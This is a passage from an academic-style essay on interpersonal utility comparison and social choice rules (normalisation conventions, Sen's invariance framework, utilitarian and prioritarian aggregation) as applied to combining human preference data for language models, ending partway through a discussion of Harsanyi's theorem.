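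A person's raw scores are their utilities multiplied by their η, so adding raw scores gives more influence to people who choose more consistently. This might be acceptable if the raters were all trying to answer the same factual question and the consistent ones were more often right. But when people want different things, it gives someone less influence because they were tired or hurried. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because different utilities can produce the same choice rates. If Ann gains 2 units from X over Y, Ben gains 1 unit from Y over X, and both have an η of 1, then X has the higher total utility. If Ann instead gained 1 unit and had an η of 2, she would choose at the same rate, but X and Y would be tied.

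Without other evidence, such as response times or willingness to pay, a common unit has to come from a convention.

### Counting just noticeable differences

The simplest convention is to treat a score point as worth the same to everyone. The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed something close to this in 1881, when he wrote that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable". Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, trace the underlying measurement to experiments on perception. For someone holding two lumps of ore, the just noticeable difference is the smallest difference in weight that she detects with some fixed probability, usually 75%. Applied to preferences, this means that a person prefers one option to another only if the gap in utility exceeds a threshold δ. Dividing each person's utilities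 by her own δ gives everyone the same unit.

On the Bradley-Terry scale, a 75% choice rate corresponds to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1 points, for everybody. Counting just noticeable differences therefore ranks options the same way as adding raw scores. Ann's gain from X is 1.8 just noticeable differences and Ben's gain from Y is 0.9, so X ranks higher. If we recorded only whether each person passed the 75% threshold, Ben wouldn't count as preferring Y.

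Argenziano and Gilboa defend the convention with everyday cases. If an old man is struggling with a heavy bag beside an athletic youngster, most people think the youngster should offer to carry it, because it is "no big deal" for him. A wheelchair user has a stronger claim to the parking space by the door than a colleague who would hardly notice two extra steps. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018), they add that the method makes only differences comparable, so nobody has to decide whether misery is the same for Ann as for Ben.

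They also give a theorem showing that society must count Ann's and Ben's just noticeable differences equally. It assumes that society's preferences have a just noticeable difference too, which we can set to 1, and that society prefers a change affecting only one person exactly when that person does. If Ann's situation improves by slightly more than one just noticeable difference, she prefers the change, so society does too, and the change's social value must be more than 1. If her situation improves by exactly one just noticeable difference, she doesn't prefer the change, so its social value can be at most 1. Since social value changes continuously, one just noticeable difference for Ann must add exactly 1. The same argument applies to Ben.

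Other economists reached similar rules in other ways. In 1952 Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz proposed adding up the levels that each person can distinguish. Ng (1975), in *Bentham or Bergson?*, started from a majority principle, roughly that society should prefer an option if at least half the people prefer it and nobody prefers the alternative. Suppose an option gives half the population a gain just too small to notice and the other half a loss just too small to notice. If the gain were slightly larger, half the people would prefer that option and nobody would prefer the alternative, while a slightly larger loss would have the opposite effect. Ng (1990) argues that society must therefore be indifferent at the boundary between these cases, and repeating such exchanges leads to an unweighted sum of utilities.

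Both arguments assume that society should ignore a loss that the person affected doesn't notice. This is plausible for sensations, because extra pleasure that someone can't perceive may not benefit her. But Ben can easily tell X and Y apart as pieces of text. He wavers because judging which is better takes attention, and the better response is worth 2 units to him whether or not he is paying attention. His η might also rise if developers improved the interface, which would give his vote more weight even though his interests hadn't changed. The same formula describes his errors and errors of perception, but the two kinds of error don't mean the same thing. The theorem also relies on changes that affect one person alone, whereas a single policy affects all users at once.

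Even with real perceptual thresholds, the convention can seem unfair. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine giving a connoisseur and a layperson one bottle of wine each, one fine and one ordinary. The connoisseur perceives many more steps between the two wines, so she gets the fine bottle, even though she probably developed her palate through earlier good fortune. They suggest that a model with changing tastes might favour the layperson, who could learn to appreciate the fine wine.

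They also argue that the method is hard to manipulate, since someone who can't detect small differences can't fake the ability. That may be true of a blind test with weights, but it isn't true of comparisons between texts. Ben could write down his first answer to each question and repeat it every time, and his fitted scores would then grow without limit.

### Giving everyone the same range

Another convention sets each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1, then adds the results across people. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proposed this for vNM utilities in *Relative Utilitarianism*, and it also solves the problem of noise in Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose a third response, Z, is worth 0 to both people. Ann's utilities for X, Y and Z are 2.5, 1.5 and 0, and Ben's are 2, 4 and 0. Ann's scores are twice her utilities and Ben's are half of his, but η cancels when we divide each person's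 scores by their range. The normalised scores are 1, 0.6 and 0 for Ann and 0.5, 1 and 0 for Ben, so Y wins by 1.6 to 1.5.

The rule is attractive because it gives everyone the same maximum influence. In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) describe this as a trade-off between probabilities. If a planner could shift one percentage point of probability from Ann's worst option to her best, or do the same for Ben, without affecting the other person, the planner would value the two shifts equally. They derive the rule from respect for unanimous preferences and three further axioms: the trade-off between two people doesn't depend on anyone else's preferences, everyone counts alike, and some redundant options don't matter. An option is redundant if each person regards it as equivalent to some lottery over the remaining options. Börgers and Choo offer the axioms as a description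 of how a planner might choose, not how one ought to.

Now add a response W that would reveal Ben's medical records. Ann thinks W is no worse than Z, but it is worth −36 to Ben.

| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, without W | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | – |
| Ben, without W | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Total, without W | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0 | – |
| Ann, with W | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, with W | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
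| Total, with W | 1.95 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0 |

X now wins, although nobody wants W and neither person's feelings about X or Y have changed. Ben has lost most of his influence over the choice between X and Y because W would be terrible for him. Börgers and Choo's axiom about redundant options doesn't prevent this, since no lottery over X, Y and Z is as bad for Ben as W.

Dhillon and Mertens accept this dependence as unavoidable. If Ann prefers X to Y, Ben prefers Y to X, and strength of preference has to come from preferences alone, we can judge whose preference is stronger only by looking at how each of them compares X and Y with other options. With just X and Y, normalising would give each person one vote and produce a tie. It follows that other options must matter, but not that the most extreme one should fix the unit.

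A person's extremes are also especially hard to estimate from comparisons. If Ann rejected Z every time, her fitted range would grow without limit, and her normalised preference between X and Y would shrink towards zero. If Ben answered at random, his fitted scores would differ slightly by chance, and stretching them to the range from 0 to 1 would make that noise look like strong preferences. Even with perfect estimates, normalising gives someone who hardly cares which response she gets the same range as someone whose health depends on the answer.

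### Giving everyone the same variance

A less extreme convention divides each person's scores by their standard deviation, so that everyone's scores have the same variance. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) tentatively defend it in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They focus on someone who is unsure which moral theory is right, but they think their arguments are also relevant to comparisons between people. They aim to give each theory or person an "equal say".

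They object that range normalisation favours people who see options as either good or bad. Suppose there are 102 possible responses. Ann values half at 1 and half at 0. Ben values one at 1, one at 0, fifty at 0.55 and fifty at 0.45. Both sets of scores already have a range of 1, so range normalisation leaves them unchanged. In a typical disagreement Ann has 1 at stake and Ben has 0.1, so she nearly always prevails. Dividing each person's scores by their standard deviation, 0.5 for Ann and about 0.086 for Ben, changes Ann's stake to 2 and Ben's to 1.17. Ann still has more influence in a typical disagreement, but less than twice as much as Ben instead of ten times as much. They also formalise equal say in two ways, and of the methods they consider, only equalising variance, as this division does, follows from reasonable assumptions under both.

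Equalising variance also cancels η, but the result depends on how much weight each option gets. In the example with W, if all four responses have equal weight, Ben's standard deviation is so large that X wins. If W gets less than about a thousandth of the weight and X, Y and Z share the rest equally, Y wins. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues propose weighting options by how likely the decision-maker initially thought each was to be available. For a language model, the natural equivalent is how often the model produces each response, which would then partly determine whose preferences prevail.

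Developers would also have to choose whether to normalise each prompt separately. If they did, Ann's preferences about a birthday greeting would count for as much as her preferences about chest pain. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that normalising each decision separately can also produce cycles. When there are only two options, each decision becomes a majority vote, so the three-way disagreement that a pooled model can't handle would produce a cycle here too. Normalising over all prompts avoids these problems, but developers would have to estimate which prompts are likely to arise.

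*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post by one of their collaborators, says that the search for a principled normalisation has in a certain sense failed. It also reports that any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences is vulnerable to lying and to the influence of irrelevant options, unless one party's preferences always decide the outcome.

Equal variance might be a claim about how much people's preferences matter to them, or a fair way to combine preferences whatever their true strengths. The first is hard to believe, since people surely differ in how much is at stake for them, so fairness is a better defence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a "utility monster", a person with preferences so strong that an ordinary sum would let her decide everything. One can limit her influence without denying the strength of her preferences, but the resulting rule no longer maximises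 total utility.

### Anchoring the scales at shared reference points

One can decide directly that certain outcomes are equally good for different people, instead of inferring a unit from the spread of each person's numbers. Adler and Decancq (2022), in *Well-Being Measurement*, describe such a method for vNM utilities, building on the work of the economist John Harsanyi. They call the combination of a person's circumstances and preferences a "history", and imagine an "ethical deliberator" who can compare how good Ann's circumstances are for someone with Ann's preferences with how good Ben's are for someone with his. Economists often call these comparisons extended preferences.

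The deliberator defers to each person's preferences between gambles when comparing histories that share those preferences, and is neutral towards risk in well-being. From these and some other assumptions, Adler and Decancq derive the formula

*w*(*a*, R) = *s*·*u*(*a*) + *t*,

where *w* is the well-being of a person with circumstances *a* and preferences R, and *u* is a vNM utility function for those preferences. The factors *s* and *t* can be different for each set of preferences, but *s* must be positive. The formula leaves open exactly what we need to compare Ann with Ben. In one of Adler and Decancq's examples, moving from one set of circumstances to another raises *u* from 1 to 3 under one person's preferences and from 1 to 5 under another's. If *s* is 50 for the first person and 1 for the second, the first gains 100 and the second gains 4. If *s* is 1 for both, the second gains more,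 4 against 2.

Two people with the same circumstances and the same preferences are surely equally well off, which is part of the case for comparing how well off different people are. But that principle doesn't set *s* and *t* when preferences differ. Adler therefore suggests choosing a "high" and a "low" set of circumstances, each of which the deliberator judges to be equally good for everyone, whatever their preferences. Assigning one number to the low set and another to the high set, and using those same two numbers on everyone's scale, determines *s* and *t* for each person.

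The same idea would correct for noise in Bradley-Terry scores. Suppose the deliberator judges that moving from a useless response L to an excellent response H benefits Ann and Ben equally. If the true gain is 4 units for both, Ann's scores for L and H will differ by 8 and Ben's by 2, because η is 2 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben. As a fraction of the distance from L to H, Ann's gain from X is 2/8 = 0.25 and Ben's gain from Y is 1/2 = 0.5, so Y correctly wins. Adding W to the list wouldn't matter either, because L and H would stay the same.

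Suitable anchors are hard to find. A response that is excellent for someone who wants a quick answer may frustrate someone who wants to learn the method, and an excellent answer about medication matters more to a patient than to a curious student. If moving from L to H were worth twice as much to Ben as to Ann, anchoring would count his gains at half their true size. It is easier to debate whether a pair of anchors is fair than whether an inherited unit such as η is, but people's preferences alone aren't enough to decide.

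Even with perfect anchors, we would still have to choose where to put zero. Setting L to 0 for everyone lets us compare levels, but a common zero can still be arbitrary. Adler and Decancq note that prioritarian rules need more than comparisons of levels and differences, and that a standard family of them also needs ratios. If the prioritarian rule adds up the square roots of people's scores, leaving two people at 4 each beats leaving them at 0 and 9, by 4 to 3. If we moved the common zero so that every score rose by 16, the unequal outcome would win by 9 to 8.94. A prioritarian therefore needs 0 to mark a level with some moral significance, not just the lower anchor.

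### Ranking policies by volume

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) try to do without a common unit. They measure the share of all possible policies that a person ranks no higher than a given policy, instead of adding people's utilities.

The method represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. For a single prompt with responses X, Y and Z, these frequencies are the probabilities of each response, and the possible policies form a triangle. Each corner represents always giving one response, and the other points represent mixtures. Ann's rank for a policy is the fraction of the triangle's area covered by policies that give her no more expected utility than that policy does. Rescaling her utilities or adding a constant doesn't change this fraction, so η has no effect. The method assumes that her numbers rank mixtures correctly, which is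 safe for vNM utilities but not for Bradley-Terry scores.

With more responses or situations, the triangle becomes a many-dimensional solid and volume replaces area. One can then apply ordinary voting rules to the ranks. Alamdari and colleagues' version of the Borda rule adds everyone's ranks and picks the policy with the highest total. In the example without W, that policy gives X 44% of the time and Y 56%, and Ann ranks it at 88% and Ben at 90%. Another rule, max-quantile, makes the lowest rank as high as possible. Its policy gives X 47% of the time, and both Ann and Ben rank it at 89%. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that everyone ranks at 1/*e* (about 37%) or higher, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The policy at the solid's centre of gravity meets this bound, but it doesn't depend on people's preferences, and other policies may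 be far better.

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on simulated inspections of five warehouses, where only one could be inspected at a time. Each simulated person cared about certain warehouses, with penalties for incidents on a different scale for each person. When five people each cared about one warehouse, maximising the sum of the raw numbers almost ignored one of them. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, was 0.44 for that rule and 0.02 for both Borda and max-quantile. But the researchers calculated the index after setting each person's range to 0–1, and they didn't test maximising the sum of those normalised numbers. The experiment shows the danger of adding raw numbers, but not that ranking by volume is better than normalising first.

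Using percentiles as the common scale still involves an interpersonal judgement, in a different form. The Borda version treats a rise of one percentile as equally important for Ann and Ben, and max-quantile treats whoever has the lower percentile as worse off. When several policies do equally well on max-quantile, Alamdari and colleagues suggest choosing the one with the highest sum of expected utilities, which they have already normalised to the range 0–1.

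Percentiles also depend on which responses count as separate options. Suppose we add a paraphrase of X that Ann and Ben both consider exactly as good as X. More of the possible policies now give some version of X, so Ann's rank for always giving Y falls from 60% to 36%. The Borda version then gives X or its paraphrase 65% of the time, up from 44%. If we instead add W, which neither person wants, the Borda version gives X 72% of the time, and Ben again loses influence.

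This sensitivity would be severe for a language model. Nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish, so a policy drawn uniformly would produce almost nothing else, and Ann and Ben would both rank every sensible policy above nearly all policies by volume. Developers could give more weight to policies near the base model, but that model's tendencies would then help determine whose preferences prevail. Computation also limits the method. Alamdari and colleagues sampled 500,000 random policies to estimate ranks in a problem with 243 states and six actions, and say that going beyond thousands of states and actions will require better algorithms.

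If every response mattered twice as much to Ben, his utilities would double but his ranks would stay the same. Alamdari and colleagues have good reason to ignore such a doubling, since behaviour alone can't reveal it. But ignoring it still determines how much Ben's interests count against Ann's, and a developer who uses their method has to defend that choice on grounds of fairness.

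## Which aggregation rules are meaningful on which scale?

Every convention in the last section puts several people's numbers on one scale by assuming something about how those numbers compare. The aggregation rule determines how strong that assumption has to be. The utilitarian rule needs a common unit but not comparable levels, and the reverse is true of leximin. In the 1970s, economists developed such observations into theorems about which rules each type of scale allows.

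### Sen's framework

Arrow's aggregation rule took a ranking from each person. In 1970 Sen proposed that it should take a utility function from each person instead, and turn these functions into one ranking of the options. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, survey what economists have proved about such rules. They start from three conditions:

- The rule produces a ranking whatever utility functions people have.
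- Two options are equally good if each person gets the same utility from both.
- The ranking of two options depends only on people's utilities for those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

If there are at least three options, these conditions together mean that the rule compares only the options' lists of numbers. When X gives Ann 1 and Ben 0, and Y gives Ann 0 and Ben 2, the rule compares (1, 0) with (0, 2), whatever X and Y are.

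Sen also required informational invariance, which means that a rule must rank the options the same way for any two sets of utility functions that carry the same information. The type of scale determines what counts as the same information. If Ann and Ben have separate ordinal scales, we can apply a different increasing transformation to each person's numbers without changing the information. If they share one ordinal scale, we have to apply the same transformation to both, so the numbers carry more information. *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) gives formulas for how many situations a rule can distinguish. With two people, three options and no ties, the number is 36 for separate ordinal scales and 720 for a shared one, so a shared scale allows more rules.

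The theorems combine invariance with some of the following axioms:

- Weak Pareto: an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it.
- Strong Pareto: an outcome is better if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off.
- Anonymity: swapping two people's numbers makes no difference.
- Separability: people who are equally well off in both outcomes don't affect the ranking.
- Continuity: if one outcome is better than another, it remains better after any small enough change in the numbers.

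| Information in the numbers | Other axioms | Rules that remain | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ordinal or interval scales | Weak Pareto, continuity | One person's utility decides everything | vNM utilities; Bradley-Terry scores if each person's η is unknown |
| One shared ordinal scale | Anonymity, strong Pareto, separability | Leximin and leximax | – |
| A shared unit but separate zeros | Anonymity, strong Pareto | Utilitarian | Bradley-Terry scores if everyone has the same η |
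| One shared interval scale | Anonymity, strong Pareto, separability, continuity | Utilitarian | vNM utilities anchored at two shared reference points |
| One shared difference scale | The same four | Utilitarian and Kolm-Pollak | – |
| One shared ratio scale | The same four | Power rules, including the utilitarian rule | – |

The results that use separability apply to three or more people. The examples in the last column are deductions from the admissible transformations of each scale, not published theorems.

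### Separate scales

Arrow's theorem covers separate ordinal scales, and Sen showed that the impossibility also holds for separate interval scales. The extra information in an interval scale concerns three or more options. Ann's vNM utilities show that the step from A to B is four times the step from B to C, but independence prevents a rule from using C when it compares A with B. That leaves only two numbers for each person, and some choice of *a* and *b* will turn them into any other two numbers in the same order. The rule can therefore use only the direction of each person's preference.

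The two-person case shows why no anonymous rule can work. Anonymity makes (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally good. If we multiply Ann's numbers by 3, and halve Ben's and then add 0.5, the lists become (3, 0.5) and (0, 1), so these must be equally good too. Then (3, 0.5) is exactly as good as (1, 0), even though both people are better off in (3, 0.5). This violates weak Pareto.

The utility of a gamble depends on the utilities of its outcomes, so people can't have just any utility function over gambles. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, shows that a rule must still compare options only by their lists of utilities if it satisfies independence and treats options as equally good when everyone does. Three outcomes and all the gambles on them are enough for his proof. Harsanyi's theorem reaches a weighted sum by requiring social preferences, like individual ones, to satisfy the vNM axioms.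 Harsanyi and Sen disagreed about whether such sums amount to utilitarianism, and Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, traces Sen's criticism to the claim that vNM utility is only ordinal. That dispute doesn't affect the first row of the table, because ordinal and interval scales have the same consequences there.

Bradley-Terry scores belong in the same row if we don't know how consistently each person chooses, because each person's scores then have their own unknown unit as well as their own zero.

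Setting each person's range to 0–1, or giving everyone the same variance, avoids dictatorship by giving up independence, which is why adding the unwanted response W could reverse the ranking of X and Y. d'Aspremont and Gevers accept that a voting procedure can produce interpersonal comparisons as a by-product in this way, but doubt that the resulting ranking is adequate for judging which outcomes are better. They also distinguish such judgements sharply from political decisions, where the procedure itself matters. Their doubt is therefore a stronger objection to using normalised scores to measure welfare than to using them to settle a disagreement fairly.

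### Shared levels

Suppose Ann and Ben share an ordinal scale, and their numbers are 4 and 5 in one outcome and 0 and 9 in another. The same increasing transformation of both people's numbers can turn these into 1 and 100 in the first outcome and 0 and 101 in the second, or into any other four numbers in the same order. So a rule that ranks the first outcome higher must rank the more equal outcome higher in every such case, however much the better-off person loses, and a rule that ranks the second higher must always favour the better-off person.

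d'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that leximin and leximax are the only rules that satisfy the axioms in this row. Leximax ranks outcomes by the best-off person, then the next best off, and so on. To exclude it, one can add a very mild axiom called minimal equity. This requires at least one case in which the rule doesn't side with the better-off of two people when their interests conflict and that person would stay better off either way.

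Continuity is harder to satisfy. Blackorby and Bossert report that if we require continuity, anonymity and weak Pareto, but not separability, the rule must rank outcomes by the welfare of whoever holds one fixed position in the distribution, such as the worst-off or the median.

### A shared unit

d'Aspremont and Gevers also proved in 1977 that when people's scales share a unit but each has its own zero, anonymity and strong Pareto leave only the utilitarian rule.

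Suppose that *u* = (*u*₁, *u*₂) and *v* = (*v*₁, *v*₂) have the same total, and let *d* = *u*₁ − *v*₁. Since the totals are equal, *d* is also *v*₂ − *u*₂. Subtracting *v*₁ from both of Ann's numbers and *u*₂ from both of Ben's changes only their zeros, so the ranking must stay the same. This turns *u* into (*d*, 0) and *v* into (0, *d*), which are equally good by anonymity. So *u* and *v* are equally good.

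For example, (5, 1) and (2, 4) both add up to 6. If we subtract 2 from Ann's numbers and 1 from Ben's, we get (3, 0) and (0, 3).

If *u* has the larger total, we can lower Ann's number in *u* until the totals match. The reduced list and *v* are then equally good, and *u* is better than the reduced list by strong Pareto, so *u* is better than *v*. The rule therefore ranks every pair of lists by their totals. With more people, we can turn any list into any other with the same total through successive transfers between two people, and the same argument applies to each transfer.

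The proof depends heavily on anonymity. If we can't compare Ann's level with Ben's, then the zeros on their scales mark unrelated levels, and moving from (3, 0) to (0, 3) doesn't mean that Ann and Ben swap levels of well-being. Anonymity therefore assumes that a gain of 3 matters equally whoever receives it. Nebel makes this assumption explicit by restating the theorem in terms of well-being itself instead of numbers, which requires a stronger principle, that the ranking depends only on the sizes of people's gains and losses and not on whose they are. This principle and strong Pareto together imply the utilitarian rule without appealing to invariance, but Nebel considers the principle nearly equivalent to the conclusion. The theorem is therefore a weak argument for utilitarianism, though it does show that people who already count equal gains equally, and can't compare levels, must add.

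The proof only adds constants to people's scores, so it also applies when the unit is fixed, as on the Bradley-Terry scale. If everyone has the same η, the sum of scores is the only anonymous rule that satisfies strong Pareto and is unaffected by changing each person's zero separately. Without anonymity, other rules also qualify, such as adding twice Ann's score to Ben's. So even if η is known to be the same for everyone, deciding how much a point should count for each person takes a further judgement, such as Edgeworth's claim that just perceivable increments of pleasure are equal for everyone.

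Taking logarithms extends the proof to separate ratio scales on which all the numbers are positive. Changing one person's unit then adds a constant to the logarithms of that person's numbers, so the only anonymous rule that satisfies strong Pareto is to add the logarithms, which ranks outcomes by the product of people's numbers. If X gives Ann 2 and Ben 3, and Y gives them 1 and 5, X ranks higher because its product is 6 and Y's is 5. Multiplying Ben's numbers by 100 changes the products to 600 and 500, so X still ranks higher. The rule can't be giving priority to whoever is worse off, even though the logarithm is strictly concave like the function in a prioritarian rule, because the ranking stays the same however much better off than Ann this rescaling makes Ben appear.

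### A shared interval scale

With one shared interval scale, we can compare both levels and gains. In 1978 Robert Deschamps and Gevers showed that any rule on this scale that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and minimal equity must either be leximin or agree with the utilitarian rule whenever two totals differ. This excludes prioritarian rules between the two. In the same year Eric Maskin proved that replacing minimal equity with continuity leaves only the utilitarian rule.

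Dropping separability allows another way to favour the worse off, which is to weight people by rank. Rules that do this, which economists call generalised Gini rules, order people from worst off to best off, multiply each person's number by a weight that is smaller for people who are better off, and add the results. Changing the common zero or unit keeps people in the same order and changes every weighted total in the same way, so the ranking of outcomes stays the same.

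The drawback of rank-based weights is that unaffected people can change the result. Suppose the weights are 3 for the worst off, 2 for the middle person and 1 for the best off. One outcome leaves Ann and Ben at 4 each, and the other leaves Ann at 1 and Ben at 9. Cara's level is the same in both.

| Cara's level | Ann 4, Ben 4 | Ann 1, Ben 9 | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3×4 + 2×4 + 10 = 30 | 3×1 + 2×9 + 10 = 31 | Unequal |
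| 0 | 3×0 + 2×4 + 4 = 12 | 3×0 + 2×1 + 9 = 11 | Equal |

A prioritarian would object that Cara has nothing at stake. For a prioritarian, the importance of a benefit to Ann depends on how well off she is, not on how many people are better or worse off than her.

### Two prioritarian rules

To keep separability and still favour the worse off, one needs more information than an interval scale provides. Two families of rules are standard.

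The Atkinson rule, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, adds up powers of people's well-being. It ranks outcomes by the sum of

*w*^(1−ε)/(1−ε),

where ε is a positive number other than 1, and by the sum of ln *w* when ε is 1. A larger ε gives more priority to the worse off. The square root that we applied to Parfit's example corresponds to ε = ½ (apart from a factor of 2, which doesn't affect the ranking), and −1/*w* corresponds to ε = 2. Multiplying everyone's well-being by *a* multiplies the sum by *a*^(1−ε), or adds the same constant to every sum when ε is 1. A change of unit therefore leaves the ranking alone, but moving the common zero can reverse it. Atkinson rules require a ratio scale, and they require every *w* to be positive.

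The Kolm-Pollak rule, named after Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, ranks outcomes by the sum of

−exp(−*u*/λ),

where *u* is a person's well-being and λ is positive. A small gain counts twice as much for Ann as for Ben if she is 0.69λ worse off than he is. As λ grows, the rule approaches the utilitarian rule, and as λ shrinks towards zero it approaches ranking by the worst-off person alone. Adding *b* to everyone's well-being multiplies every term by exp(−*b*/λ), so the ranking stays the same. This works because the degree of priority depends only on the gap between people. If we add *b* to Ben's numbers alone, we change his priority relative to Ann's, so the rule still needs level comparability, which Bradley-Terry scores with separate zeros lack.

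The Kolm-Pollak rule is sensitive to the unit, however. Suppose λ is 10, and one outcome leaves Ann and Ben at 10 each while another leaves them at 5 and 20. The equal outcome ranks higher, with a score of −0.736 against −0.742. If we halve Ann's and Ben's numbers but keep λ at 10, the unequal outcome ranks higher, with −1.147 against −1.213.

### Negative well-being

One family of rules tolerates a change of unit, and the other a change of zero. The Atkinson rule seems the better choice on a ratio scale, but some lives may be worse than a neutral level and so have negative values. The rule would then need the square root of a negative number, which isn't a real number.

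Blackorby and Bossert give the general form of every rule that satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and continuity on a shared ratio scale that includes negative numbers. A person at or above zero contributes *w*^*r* to the total, and a person below zero contributes −β(−*w*)^*r*, where *r* and β are positive. We can check whether any of these rules is prioritarian:

- If *r* is less than 1, the rule favours equality among people above zero but inequality among people below it. With *r* = ½ and β = 1, leaving two people at −4 scores −4, while leaving one at 0 and the other at −8 scores −2.83. The rule would rather concentrate the suffering on one person.
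- If *r* is greater than 1, the problem moves to people above zero. With *r* = 2, leaving two people at 4 scores 32, while leaving them at 0 and 8 scores 64.
- If *r* is exactly 1, a β above 1 gives extra weight to people below zero. But the rule gives no priority to someone at 1 over someone at 100, or to someone at −100 over someone at −1.

Every continuous prioritarian rule is affected by a change of unit when well-being can be negative. Leximin is unaffected, but it isn't continuous, because it lets a tiny gain to the worst-off person outweigh any loss to people who are better off.

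Nebel (2024), in *Extensive measurement in social choice*, finds it implausible that well-being is always positive, a claim that could be used to avoid the result. Nebel explains that constructing a ratio scale requires a way of combining amounts that works like addition. For length, one can lay rods end to end, and for well-being, one might imagine a person living one life and then another. If every amount of well-being were positive, living a second life, even one full of torture, would always be better than having only the first.

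### A change of unit or a change in well-being?

Nebel objects that invariance treats a change of unit like a real change in well-being. The objection goes back to Sen, who accepted in 1977 that the ranking should stay the same when only the unit changes, but called the requirement "quite a restriction" when everyone becomes better off.

Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, show that the standard framework rules out some intelligible views because it treats the two cases alike. For example, suppose we measure well-being by life expectancy and consider 25 years the minimum acceptable level. If everyone reaches the minimum in both options, we choose the option with the higher total. Otherwise, we choose the option whose worst-off person has the higher life expectancy.

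| Situation | X (Ann, Ben) | Y (Ann, Ben) | Our choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lives, in years | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | X |
| Lives half as long, in years | 20, 35 | 25, 25 | Y |
| Lives half as long, in half-years | 40, 70 | 50, 50 | Y |

Sen's framework requires the same choice in the first and third rows because their numbers are identical. Invariance also requires the same choice in the second and third rows, which describe the same lives in different units. Our view fails this test, but it is clear. The minimum is 25 years, or 50 half-years, and keeping the number 25 after changing the unit would be a mistake.

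Morreau and Weymark therefore attach a description of the scale to each set of numbers. Their version of invariance requires the same ranking only when we convert both the numbers and the scale, so it no longer favours particular rules. We can choose any rule that satisfies the other axioms on one scale, and invariance then determines how to express it on other scales. The two-person proof also fails, because moving Ann's zero changes the scale, and the rule for the new scale can adjust for the change. Arrow's theorem no longer applies either if the numbers work like grades with fixed meanings, because a grade contains more information than a ranking.

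Nebel goes further by working with amounts of well-being instead of numbers. In the Kolm-Pollak rule, he treats λ as an amount of well-being, so *u*/λ is a ratio of two amounts. If λ is 10 in one unit, it is 20 in a unit half the size, and every ratio stays the same. Halving everybody's well-being while λ stays fixed can still reverse the ranking, but this is a real change in well-being, and a prioritarian may have good reason to respond to it.

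Nebel argues by analogy to radioactive decay that this does not make λ a natural unit of well-being. A law of decay contains a fixed amount of time, such as a half-life, but nobody infers that time has a natural unit. The constant belongs to the law, not to the structure of time, and λ could likewise belong to a moral law. Merely ordinal scales allow similar rules. For example, a rule could first count how many people are above some special level and then break ties with leximin, just as a collector might want only rocks above a certain hardness on the Mohs scale.

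One argument for invariance is that we may be able to tell how well off people are only by comparing them with each other and with how they would be in other outcomes. If so, no evidence could show whether everyone was twice as well off as we thought, and a ranking that depended on this might be unknowable. Nebel accepts this, but notes that we could still be sure of other rankings, such as those that follow from strong Pareto. He also suggests that we might learn about people's well-being from confident judgements about which outcomes are better. But he grants that a theory without special levels or amounts is simpler, and preferable if other things are equal.

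Nebel's reply seems to me too important to treat as a technicality, so it matters what it establishes.

The Kolm-Pollak rule is a counterexample to the claim that prioritarian rules are meaningless on an interval or ratio scale. One can state the rule without inventing any information about well-being, provided that people's levels are comparable and λ is a definite amount.

The reply doesn't supply that amount or the comparisons. Suppose two responses leave Ann and Ben at (10, 10) and (5, 20) on a shared scale whose unit is unknown. The equal outcome is better if λ corresponds to 10 points, and the unequal one is better if it corresponds to 20. Both versions of the rule are meaningful, but the numbers don't determine which to use. A program that receives only these numbers must give the same answer in either case, so invariance still limits what developers can justify from their data, even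 if it doesn't limit which ethical theories make sense.

The same gap appears when people's scales are entirely separate. Nebel describes a rule that chooses a special interval for each person, divides each person's gain or loss by that interval, and adds the results. This rule doesn't compare Ann's well-being with Ben's at all. If we used the step from the useless response L to the excellent response H as each person's interval, we would get the same formula as anchoring, without claiming that the step benefits Ann and Ben equally. But we would still have to explain why those two intervals should carry equal weight. Nebel rejects an extreme version that adds up arbitrary utility functions chosen to represent people's rankings. He compares it to ranking objects by the sum of their mass in grams and their height in inches.

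## Is prioritarianism well defined on the von Neumann-Morgenstern scale?

Suppose that Ann's and Ben's vNM utilities share a unit and a zero, and that the zero marks some morally important level. Then the sum of the square roots of their utilities ranks every outcome unambiguously. But vNM utilities represent preferences between gambles, so we can also ask how a prioritarian rule should rank gambles, and here the rule conflicts with a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955.

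### Harsanyi's theorem

Most welfare economists of the early 1950s, including Arrow, studied options whose results everyone knew in advance. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, describe Harsanyi as "running against the tide" when he applied von Neumann and Morgenstern's new decision theory to the welfare of a whole society. His theorem makes three assumptions:

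- Each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the vNM axioms.
- Society's preferences, meaning an observer's ranking of gambles as better or worse overall, satisfy them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. If someone prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, society prefers the first. Economists call this the ex ante Pareto principle, because it concerns people's preferences before they know the outcome.

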